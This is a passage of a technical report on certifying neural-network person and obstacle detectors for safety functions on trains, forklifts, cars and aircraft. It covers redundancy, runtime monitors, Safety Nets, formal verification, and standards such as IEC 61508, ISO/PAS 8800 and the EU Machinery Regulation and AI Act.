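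These were small academic tasks, but object detectors also share many errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran up to five detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They counted both missed objects and false alarms as errors, and measured the share of detections that every detector got wrong:

| Number in use | Different detectors, one camera | One detector, several cameras |
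|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Five independent detectors, each as error-prone as the first, would all be wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. The rate of shared errors also depended on which detectors were paired. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, shared errors on 14.5 per cent of detections, compared with 7.1 per cent for the pair with the fewest shared errors, which had quite different designs.

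Going from one detector to five thus cut the errors shared by every detector in the set by a factor of about four. For the freight train to meet its limit, the six channels combined must miss obstacles about 33,000 times less often than a single channel does. None of the experiments comes close to that reduction, though they do not rule it out for a better mix of channels.

Using more accurate networks may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Errors were more strongly correlated among the more accurate models. Object detectors may behave differently, but finished products can share weaknesses too, as the Honda and the Mazda did with reflective strips in the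 IIHS track tests.

### Different kinds of sensor

All six channels on the freight train use cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow or a sandstorm can affect every camera at once, but they expect at least one channel to detect the problem and stop the train. For example, dense fog produces successive images with no recognisable shapes, and a sandstorm produces white noise. This is plausible for severe conditions, but dusk or light rain is more dangerous in this respect because the images still look normal while faint obstacles become harder to see.

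Gleirscher and colleagues recommend combining cameras with radar and lidar to reduce the rate further. Sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect radar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* describes it as reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently for isolated problems like this, but not for faults that arise after the sensors have recorded their data. A frozen frame or a software delay corrupts the data before the system combines them. Poor calibration can shift an object's apparent position while every sensor still appears to work normally.

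Some physical conditions also affect several kinds of sensor. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty distinguishing it from the background. Obstacles on railway tracks are often stationary. The framework concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce the influence of such common factors but not entirely eliminate it.

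Counting sensors can also overstate redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture (2026)* points out that each kind of sensor provides only part of the information a vehicle needs. If a forklift's radar cannot detect a person beside a metal rack and its camera cannot see in the dark, neither of its two sensors can detect a person beside a rack in the dark. Assessors therefore need to count how many sensors work in each condition.

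### The objection from the railway standard

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. A neural network's misses are systematic failures, so on this reading developers may not multiply two detectors' miss rates (0.04 × 0.04) to get a combined miss rate.

Gleirscher and colleagues raise this objection themselves and agree that current railway standards alone cannot support certification. They therefore assess the obstacle detector under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets developers include failures caused by imperfect machine learning in their calculations. Peleska and colleagues add the car standard ISO 21448 for the same purpose.

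This reply gives the developers a way to present their case, but does not make it correct. EN 50129 excludes design faults because they may be common to several channels, and choosing another standard does not change how often that happens. UL 4600 sets no numerical integrity target, so the developers still have to justify the 10⁻⁷ limit and the independence assumption. The study also uses EN 50129 selectively, citing one of its rules to argue that the system need not detect triple faults, even though an undetected failure of all three modules is exactly the event that the train has to avoid.

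Redundancy can help against systematic failures, as the experiments with AI-written programs and object detectors both show. An assessor could reasonably give credit for a measured reduction by a factor of three or four, but that is much smaller than the reduction calculated by cubing a module's failure probability.

### The cost in false stops

A voter that stops the train whenever any channel reports an obstacle reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If each of the six channels misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and they do so at different times, the train stops unnecessarily every 167 hours, or about once a week. A fleet of 100 trains running day and night would make 14 such stops a day. If the channels tend to misclassify the same shadows, there will be fewer false stops, but they may well miss the same obstacles too.

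Nagao and Machida's results show the same trade-off. At least one of five cameras gave the right result more often than a single camera did. But when they accepted every object detected in any view, the mean average precision, which also counts false alarms, fell from 0.522 to 0.387. Requiring all five views to agree lowered it further, to 0.308. With different detectors on one camera, the best score was 0.609, from four detectors when at least half had to agree. Adding a fifth lowered the score under every voting rule.

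Peleska and colleagues suggest reducing false stops by letting the train continue if two of the three modules report a clear track. The system then fails when any two modules miss the same obstacle. Even with independent misses, its rate would be about

2/24 × 3 × 0.0016² ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or six times the limit. Each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, which is why they propose this change only after better training. It would also make shared errors more dangerous, because the third module could no longer stop the train by itself.

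## Conventional safeguards and exhaustive checking

When learned detectors vote, safety still depends on how often they all miss the same person. Engineers can avoid proving how rare that is by giving the safety function to a simple conventional device and using the learned component only to improve performance. For some functions, they can instead check the learned component's output for every possible input.

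### Giving the safety function to a conventional device

A forklift can carry a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the area ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The scanner stops the forklift if anything is inside a set zone, so it does not have to recognise people. Its logic compares a measured distance with a stored one, which engineers can specify, review and certify in the usual way.

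Suppose the risk analysis requires SIL 2, and the scanner, its wiring and the brakes together have a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. The forklift then meets the requirement even if its camera-based detector misses every person. The formula for persistent hardware faults, PFH ≈ λ, does not include the number of demands or the detector's miss rate. The detector is still useful because it can recognise people from further away and slow the forklift early, so the scanner rarely has to force an emergency stop.

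The scanner protects people only if the forklift can stop within the zone. With a five-metre zone, a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s², the forklift can travel at up to about 13 km/h, a limit that a conventional speed limiter can enforce. A freight train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs almost 800 metres to stop, far beyond the range of such a scanner.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) explains that in this design the conventional safety mechanism takes on the whole SIL originally assigned to the learned component, which then counts as not safety-related. The two must be sufficiently independent, so engineers have to find and remove common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply. They also have to look for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to the other. For example, the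 detector's computer might flood the forklift's data network and delay the scanner's stop command.

### The argument for safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that developers should try such designs before trying to make the AI itself safe. In their view, making an AI safe means constraining it, which removes some of the benefit of using it. They also point out that people usually want AI in a system for reasons other than safety.

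Their example is a modern car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use AI freely, because a separate collision-avoidance function protects the passengers if they go wrong. Collision avoidance itself could use radar or lidar with simple rules, and lane keeping could follow a cable buried in the road. An AI error then only triggers the safety function unnecessarily, which makes it a reliability problem. Because the safety argument does not depend on how the AI works, the AI could even go on learning in service. (The cable shows what this can cost, since someone would have to lay it under every road the car uses.)

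Extra triggering can be harmful, however. If a learned controller ran the reactor and caused one demand a month instead of one every ten years, a shutdown that fails once in 1,000 demands would allow a dangerous event every 83 years on average, instead of every 10,000. The AI's error rate therefore still affects safety for low-demand functions.

Winther and Fredriksen limit this effect by keeping the old controller. In every control cycle, a monitor checks the plant's state and selects either the AI or the old controller to act next. They also consider plants with no separate safety function, where the old controller alone kept the plant safe. For these plants, developers have to show that the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. This is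 feasible for a tank that takes ten minutes to overflow, but much harder for a process that becomes dangerous in a fraction of a second.

### Functions with no conventional equivalent

A forklift has to drive up to pallets to lift them, which it couldn't do if its scanner stopped it for every object. If engineers suspend the scanner's stop for pallets, the system must tell a pallet from a crouching person, and making that distinction becomes the safety function. A learned component can safely add stops to those the scanner makes, but it needs the full integrity level if it can cancel any of them.

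A car on a public road has the same problem with plastic bags, parked bicycles and people standing on the pavement. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if developers cannot provide enough assurance for the AI in such a case.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that conventional safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the state of the system and its surroundings and specify what makes it hazardous. A gauge can measure the level in a tank, but no comparable instrument shows whether there is a person in an aisle. Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks.

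### What a runtime monitor can gain

When only a neural network can do the job, developers often add a **runtime monitor**, a program that checks the network's inputs, internal values or outputs during operation and brings the system to a safe state if it detects a problem. If a detector misses one person in 12 and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these misses in time to stop the forklift, the combination misses one person in 120. This reduces the gap to SIL 3 at ten demands an hour from 7.2 powers of ten to 6.2.

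To close the whole gap, the monitor could overlook only one in about 17 million of the detector's misses. By the zero-failure rule, showing this would require a test in which the monitor catches all of 50 million misses. The detector would have to encounter 600 million people to produce that many misses, which is the same number of people needed to test the complete system.

Most monitors that have been measured improve integrity by much less than a factor of ten. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that locates runways, using 2,212 synthetic images of landing approaches. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, a second compared properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the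 network.

With all three monitors in use, the share of images with an uncaught error fell to 10.5 per cent. The monitors rejected 48 per cent of the images that the network got wrong, but also 39 per cent of those it got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The monitor for unfamiliar images contributed least to telling the two groups apart. By itself, it rejected 20 per cent of the images the network got wrong and 19 per cent of those it got right. On images with heavy noise, it caught every error because it rejected every image. On images with a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught 16 per cent of errors.

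Such monitors do poorly because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, also found little benefit when they tested a person detector on everyday photographs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of people. Three standard methods for rejecting unfamiliar inputs raised this to at most 65.5 per cent in the images they accepted.

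Zimmermann and colleagues instead trained a monitor on examples of the detector's own misses. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats disagreement as a warning. When set to reject 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had found everybody, the monitor raised the share of people found in accepted images to 84.5 per cent. In bad weather the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also high for a camera that takes 30 images a second. It amounts to 1.5 false alarms every second, although many would come in runs.

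*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports the best result, using a monitor that applies a fixed rule. Anything the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. The detector failed in 31 of 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives.

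| Monitor | Test | Fall in uncaught errors | Gain in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three combined (Dario and colleagues) | runway images | 48% | 0.3 |
| Trained on misses (Zimmermann and colleagues) | everyday photographs | 57% | 0.4 |
| Same monitor | bad weather | 16% | 0.1 |
| Fixed rule (Yang and Wang) | difficult simulated drives | 94% | 1.2 |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 31 failures, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang also counted a drive as a failure if it broke the same requirement that the monitor checks, which favours the monitor. Above all, the rule applies only to objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so it can flag a pedestrian who flickers or vanishes but not a person whom the detector never recognises.

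In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the detector must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. Developers can check this in a simulator, where they know the pedestrians' positions, but a monitor on the road would need a reliable person detector to apply the rule.

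### Safety Nets

Some functions have so few inputs that developers can check every combination on a grid. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, takes a handful of measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and issues advice such as "turn left" or "climb". Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in a few megabytes but gets some entries wrong.

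*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) describes a method that stores the errors separately. The researchers train networks on every entry in the table, test them on the same entries, and copy the correct advice for each entry the networks get wrong into a small lookup table. In flight, the system searches the lookup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. This combination, called a **Safety Net**, therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point.

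Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turning and one for climbing and descending. Each version divides the work among several networks.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct by themselves | 99.65% | 97.77% |
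| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The vertical networks are wrong at 2.23 per cent of points, or about 814,000. That error rate would rule out a person detector, but here it only makes the lookup table larger. Overfitting is not a problem either, because the networks will never receive an input that was missing from their training data. Christensen and colleagues therefore want them to memorise as much as possible. On a desktop processor, either system produces an answer in under 50 microseconds on average, and ACAS X needs about one answer a second.

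Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest one. If the 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Checking the grid points guarantees that the advice matches the table at the rounded position. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, so it may give different advice at the actual position, and the check does not show how often this happens.

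Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, that avoided this weakness. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box. They stored the table's entries for every box where the proof failed. This method covers the space between grid points, but they applied it only to fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

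The 2026 systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points per network, about 22,000 times as many. They expect the full system's Safety Net to be considerably larger and do not offer their figures as an estimate of its size. A Safety Net also reproduces any mistakes in the original table.

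A person detector cannot have a Safety Net of this kind because it has too many possible inputs to check. Even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. There is also no table of correct answers to compare the network with, so a faster computer would not be enough.

### What formal verification can prove

**Formal verification** uses a mathematical proof to cover a whole region of inputs at once, including everything between the grid points. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as showing that

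ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X,

where f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and ψ is the required property of the output.

Most tools calculate limits on what each layer of the network can produce. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these two results, adding their ranges gives −4 to 4. The true result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but a tool that only adds ranges could not prove that the output stays below 3. Better tools track how both results depend on the same inputs. If the limits are still too loose, the tools split the input region into smaller ones and try again until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

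Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks on which researchers currently compare such tools:

| Network | Weights | Input values | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | advice stays within limits for a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | label survives a change of one brightness level in every pixel |
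| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | label survives small changes to the pixels |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | label survives changes to selected pixels or all of them |

The tools do not solve all of these problems within the time limit. Memory is a common obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on some networks without changing the results, and completed a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The tools may improve quickly. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

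The proofs also have to allow for rounding. Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an input close to the limit can satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another. Before 2026, the competition allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct.

Even a sound proof of this kind gives little evidence about whether a detector will find people. The image properties in the table are examples of **local robustness**, meaning the network gives the same answer for all images very close to a particular one. A change of one brightness level is invisible to the eye, but a person taking a step changes many pixels by far more, so a proof for one camera frame does not extend to the next. The two small vision transformers also label only 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, even though they may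 be robust around some of those images.

Object detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they also have to locate each object. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's detector, a much reduced version for images of 52 by 52 pixels. The task is to prove that an existing detection survives limited changes to the pixels.

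### Why "a person is present" is hard to specify

Proving that a detector finds people would require the input set X to contain every image that shows a person and no others. For collision avoidance, engineers can define X by ranges of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can define a person in pixels. Yang and Wang call a requirement such as "the car should detect pedestrians in front of it" useless for verification. Their own rule specifies distance, confidence and time precisely, but it relies on the detector's output to determine what counts as a pedestrian.

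One of the competition's benchmarks avoids the problem by using a second network that generates images. This network takes five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for variations in the scene, and produces a picture of that vehicle. The tools then try to prove that the distance estimated from the picture is close to the distance given to the generator. Five numbers are few enough to define X by simple ranges, and the proof covers every picture that the generator produces from numbers in those ranges.

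The same method could work for people in a warehouse, but developers would have to show that the generator can produce every kind of person and scene that the forklift will meet. No proof about the detector can establish that. If the generator never learned to generate images of someone lying behind a pallet, the proof would not cover that person.

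## What standards and laws permit

Neither proofs nor practical tests can show that a learned detector finds people reliably enough for SIL 3, so a manufacturer has to persuade an assessor by other means. As of December 2026, an assessor can accept a learned component that works alongside a conventional safety function, but IEC 61508 and the railway and machinery standards do not yet contain requirements for a learned component that performs the safety function itself.

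EU regulations bind anyone who sells in the EU. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and IEC calls its own publications recommendations, but manufacturers usually follow them. The EU lists some standards, known as harmonised standards, under particular laws. If a product meets one, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers in that law. IEC 61508 is not listed for machinery, but two standards for machine controls, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, are.

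| Document | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | EU law | applies until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | EU law | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act 2024/1689 | EU law | in force, but its duties for safety components of products do not apply yet |
| IEC 61508:2010 | standard | current edition |
| IEC 61508, third edition | standard | final vote closed, not yet published |
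| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | technical specification | draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | technical report (guidance) | published |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicle standards | published |
| EN 50126, EN 50129, EN 50716 | railway standards | published |
| EASA concept paper on machine learning | guidance | published |

### The "not recommended" entry in IEC 61508:2010

The current edition of IEC 61508 rates software techniques by SIL. It is neutral on "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Braband and Schäbe quote the standard's explanation, which describes AI that predicts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. The next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, is also "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. Braband and Schäbe conclude that both entries concern a control system that changes its own behaviour after a fault. For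 example, a forklift's brake controller might lose a sensor and work out how to operate without it, which nobody could fully check in advance. A network that detects people is part of the intended function, so in their view the AI entry does not apply to it.

Many readers treat the entry as a general ban. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the standard advises against AI at SIL 2 and above because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. The paper finds the same strictness in standards for railway software, process plants, machinery, nuclear power and aviation. It names ISO 26262, the car standard, as the only one that allows AI, on the grounds that the standard does not mention it. That omission is weak permission, because it does not make rules written for specified and reviewed code suitable for learned weights.

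The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it does not help a person detector much. A developer may use even a "not recommended" technique after documenting the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The main obstacle is that the rest of the standard requires a traceable software specification. A person detector has none, so it falls short even at SIL 1, where the entry for AI is neutral.

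Developers in Britain may argue for safety from first principles when there are no recognised standards to follow, according to IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution. British authorities require proof of safety where necessary, and developers normally provide it by following recognised standards. The IET finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI and recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences can be severe. It also warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

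### The third edition and TS 22440

The third edition replaces the single entry with three **software technology classes**. Developers can build and review class I software using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II software, but additional methods can cover what they lack. No sufficient set of methods is known for class III software.

The draft of Part 1 that IEC circulated in February 2025 applies to class I and, in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. Class III appears only in a note, which allows manufacturers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs class III software. A supplier could therefore correctly describe a computer board as suitable for SIL 3 even though the network running on it has no SIL.

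The final votes on Parts 1, 2, 3 and 5 closed on 13 November 2026, and all four are still listed as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The final text may differ from the 2025 draft, but IEC's summary of the changes confirms that the scope now deals with AI through the technology classes. It also mentions new requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change such as retraining.

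TS 22440 is further behind. The vote on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) still described the specification as a committee draft, a stage at which reviewers can change a lot. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The first part will contain requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional functions that protect against AI, and for AI tools used in development. Developers are meant to use it with the functional safety standard for their industry.

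The third edition may therefore come out before the specification it needs for class II. Until both are available, an assessor can use the drafts to see what the requirements are likely to be, but cannot certify anything against them.

### Usage levels in TR 5469

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. As a technical report it gives information and sets no requirements. It combines the class of the technology with a **usage level**, which depends on how much the AI can affect the safety function. There are six levels:

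| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions | a detector that stops a forklift for people |
| A2 | part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | a network that checks a laser scanner for signs of wear |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that makes decisions automatically | a program that writes the scanner's stopping logic |
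| B2 | used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | a program that writes the code for a maintenance display |
| C | outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | a navigation network that drives close to people, so that the scanner has to stop the forklift more often |
| D | outside the safety function, and kept from affecting it | a network that counts pallets on a separate computer |

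At level A1 the class largely decides what an assessor can accept:

| Class at level A1 | Example | Basis for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| I | a stopping controller that uses a braking-distance formula with two coefficients fitted to test drives | existing standards, because engineers can check the formula against physics |
| II | a collision-avoidance network with a small fixed set of inputs, checked at every one of them | existing standards plus the exhaustive check |
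| III | a person detector at SIL 3 with ten demands an hour | none known |

The first example also learns from data, but ISO/IEC explain that a model can be transparent and complete enough for functional safety if it follows a known scientific relationship. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for railways. They warn that tools for explaining a neural network only approximate its reasoning. They consider simple models, such as decision trees, currently the only safe way to get trustworthy explanations.

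Developers will probably want to put person detectors in class II, but the right class depends on the target as well as the technology. At SIL 1 with one demand a day, a detector allowed half the PFH limit can miss about one person in 8,300. Testers could show this with 25,000 independent encounters without a miss, so methods for checking the failure rate exist. At SIL 3 with ten demands an hour, they would need 600 million. The same network could reasonably be in class II for the first job and class III for the second. If assessors apply the classes this way, the third edition will leave out the functions with the strictest limits.

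At the other levels, the class matters less. If a program writes the scanner's stopping logic (B1), engineers can review and test the finished code like any other. If a network checks the scanner for wear (A2), engineers must show that the network's errors cannot block a stop, and they may count only the faults it has been shown to find. For the navigation network (C), they must include the extra demands it causes in the risk analysis.

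Flehmig and colleagues give a detailed example of level D. Their system is for ships that take on compressed hydrogen, which can leak into a closed room on board. Two learned models estimate the size of the leak and predict how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. Even if the prediction is wrong, a separate shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves when the sensors measure enough hydrogen to burn, about 4 per cent in air.

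They conclude that existing ways of reducing risk are sufficient at this level for every class, and that the models may even be updated during operation. At level A1, continued learning would be a serious problem because, as ISO/IEC point out, it changes the component's behaviour from what engineers tested.

The hydrogen system's place at level D is less certain. Its models and the shutdown system can use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. Operators may also come to rely on the predictions and do nothing when the system wrongly predicts that the gas will disperse. The shutdown would then have to act more often, which is the kind of indirect effect that defines level C. An assessor should therefore ask how operators will behave after a year of mostly correct predictions, as well as whether the two systems have separate computers.

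### Numerical targets in cars, railways and aviation

Each of these industries has its own grades. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares them by approximate hourly failure rate. The strictest grades look alike, but their numbers limit different things:

| Field | Strictest grade | Approximate rate per hour | What the number limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | dangerous failures of a whole safety function |
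| Railways | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | occurrences of a hazard, for each function |
| Cars | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | random hardware failures |
| Aviation | Level A | 10⁻⁹ | catastrophic failures of an aircraft system |

None of them sets a separate number for a learned component. Developers have to work one out from the limit for the whole function.

#### Road vehicles

Car manufacturers have the most complete set of documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how three of them fit together. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken wire or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the trained model and the AI system around it. Conventional parts of that system, such as a program that prepares the sensor data, stay under ISO 26262.

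One example is a network that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A simple monitor therefore checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Engineers can assign the strict safety requirements to this monitor and develop it using conventional methods.

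Skoglund and colleagues stress that this works fully only if the monitor can step in for every way the network can fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network, and developers have to meet them under ISO/PAS 8800. This is usually the case for pedestrian detection. If the network cannot meet its requirements, developers have to change the system around it, for instance by adding a different kind of sensor or restricting the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

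ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) includes conformity requirements, so a manufacturer can claim to have met it, but that claim does not mean that the network has reached a particular miss rate. The hourly rates in ISO 26262 apply only to random hardware failures, not to a network missing a pedestrian. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The EU type-approval rules for automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, set out an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may justify a different one. The criterion applies to the whole vehicle, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much of the permitted risk the detector may contribute.

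#### Railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that on the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking (which keeps trains off conflicting routes) and train speed control are SIL 4, while door control is SIL 3. They describe SIL 4 as allowing one failure in 100,000 years, which is roughly the strict end of the SIL 4 band. The highest failure rate SIL 4 actually permits is one in about 11,400 years.

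EN 50716 replaced the older railway software standard, EN 50128, in 2023. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find that current standards do not fully address AI-specific problems, which makes compliance difficult to assess. They call for dedicated AI safety specifications. EN 50129's rule on redundancy is another obstacle because it prevents developers from multiplying the miss rates of several networks. For now, an assessor can accept AI for tasks such as predicting when a set of points will need maintenance, while a conventional system keeps the trains apart.

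#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications by how much authority they have. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 works in a team with one, and level 3 acts with a high degree of autonomy. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers the first two levels and only models that no longer learn in service. The paper is guidance that applicants can use as a basis for agreeing with the agency on how to show compliance. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more formal rules.

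General aircraft safety rules set the numerical limits according to how serious a failure would be. The applicant derives the network's required performance from the applicable limit, much as Pai did for the No Entry signs, and must then show that test results will hold for new data. This approach works best for functions with lenient limits.

### The Machinery Regulation

The most important law for the forklift is the EU's Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027, it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, which does not mention machine learning. The regulation expressly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component, even if the software is sold without a machine.

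It also has a stricter procedure for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The manufacturer cannot approve such a component without an assessment by an independent body. A machine with such a system built in also needs an independent assessment, but only of that system.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector with frozen weights. The rule could apply because the detector's behaviour evolved during training, or it could cover only components that go on learning in use. A supplier that sells a person detector as a separate product will probably need an independent body either way, because devices that detect people are on another list in the regulation. Their manufacturers may assess them without an independent body only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and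 no harmonised standard does this for learned detectors. A forklift manufacturer that builds its own detector with frozen weights has more to gain from the narrower reading, and would be wise to settle the question with an independent body before completing the design.

The regulation also requires that software-based safety systems can record data on their safety decisions, and that these records are available for a year. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within the tasks and space defined by the manufacturer. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. Those limits come from standards such as ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, and it is difficult for the manufacturer to show that a neural network meets them.

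### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. As adopted in 2024, it treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the product falls under certain EU laws, including machinery law, and those laws require an independent assessment. A learned detector is therefore high-risk if the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess it.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The system must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and the supplier must state its accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Act does not set a minimum. A forklift supplier would have to state its detector's accuracy, but a miss rate of either 1 in 12 or 1 in 200 million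 could comply if it were appropriate to the purpose.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to be high-risk and therefore subject to strict requirements. However, most of these requirements do not apply directly to trains, cars and aircraft. The EU has to take them into account when it writes the separate rules for those industries.

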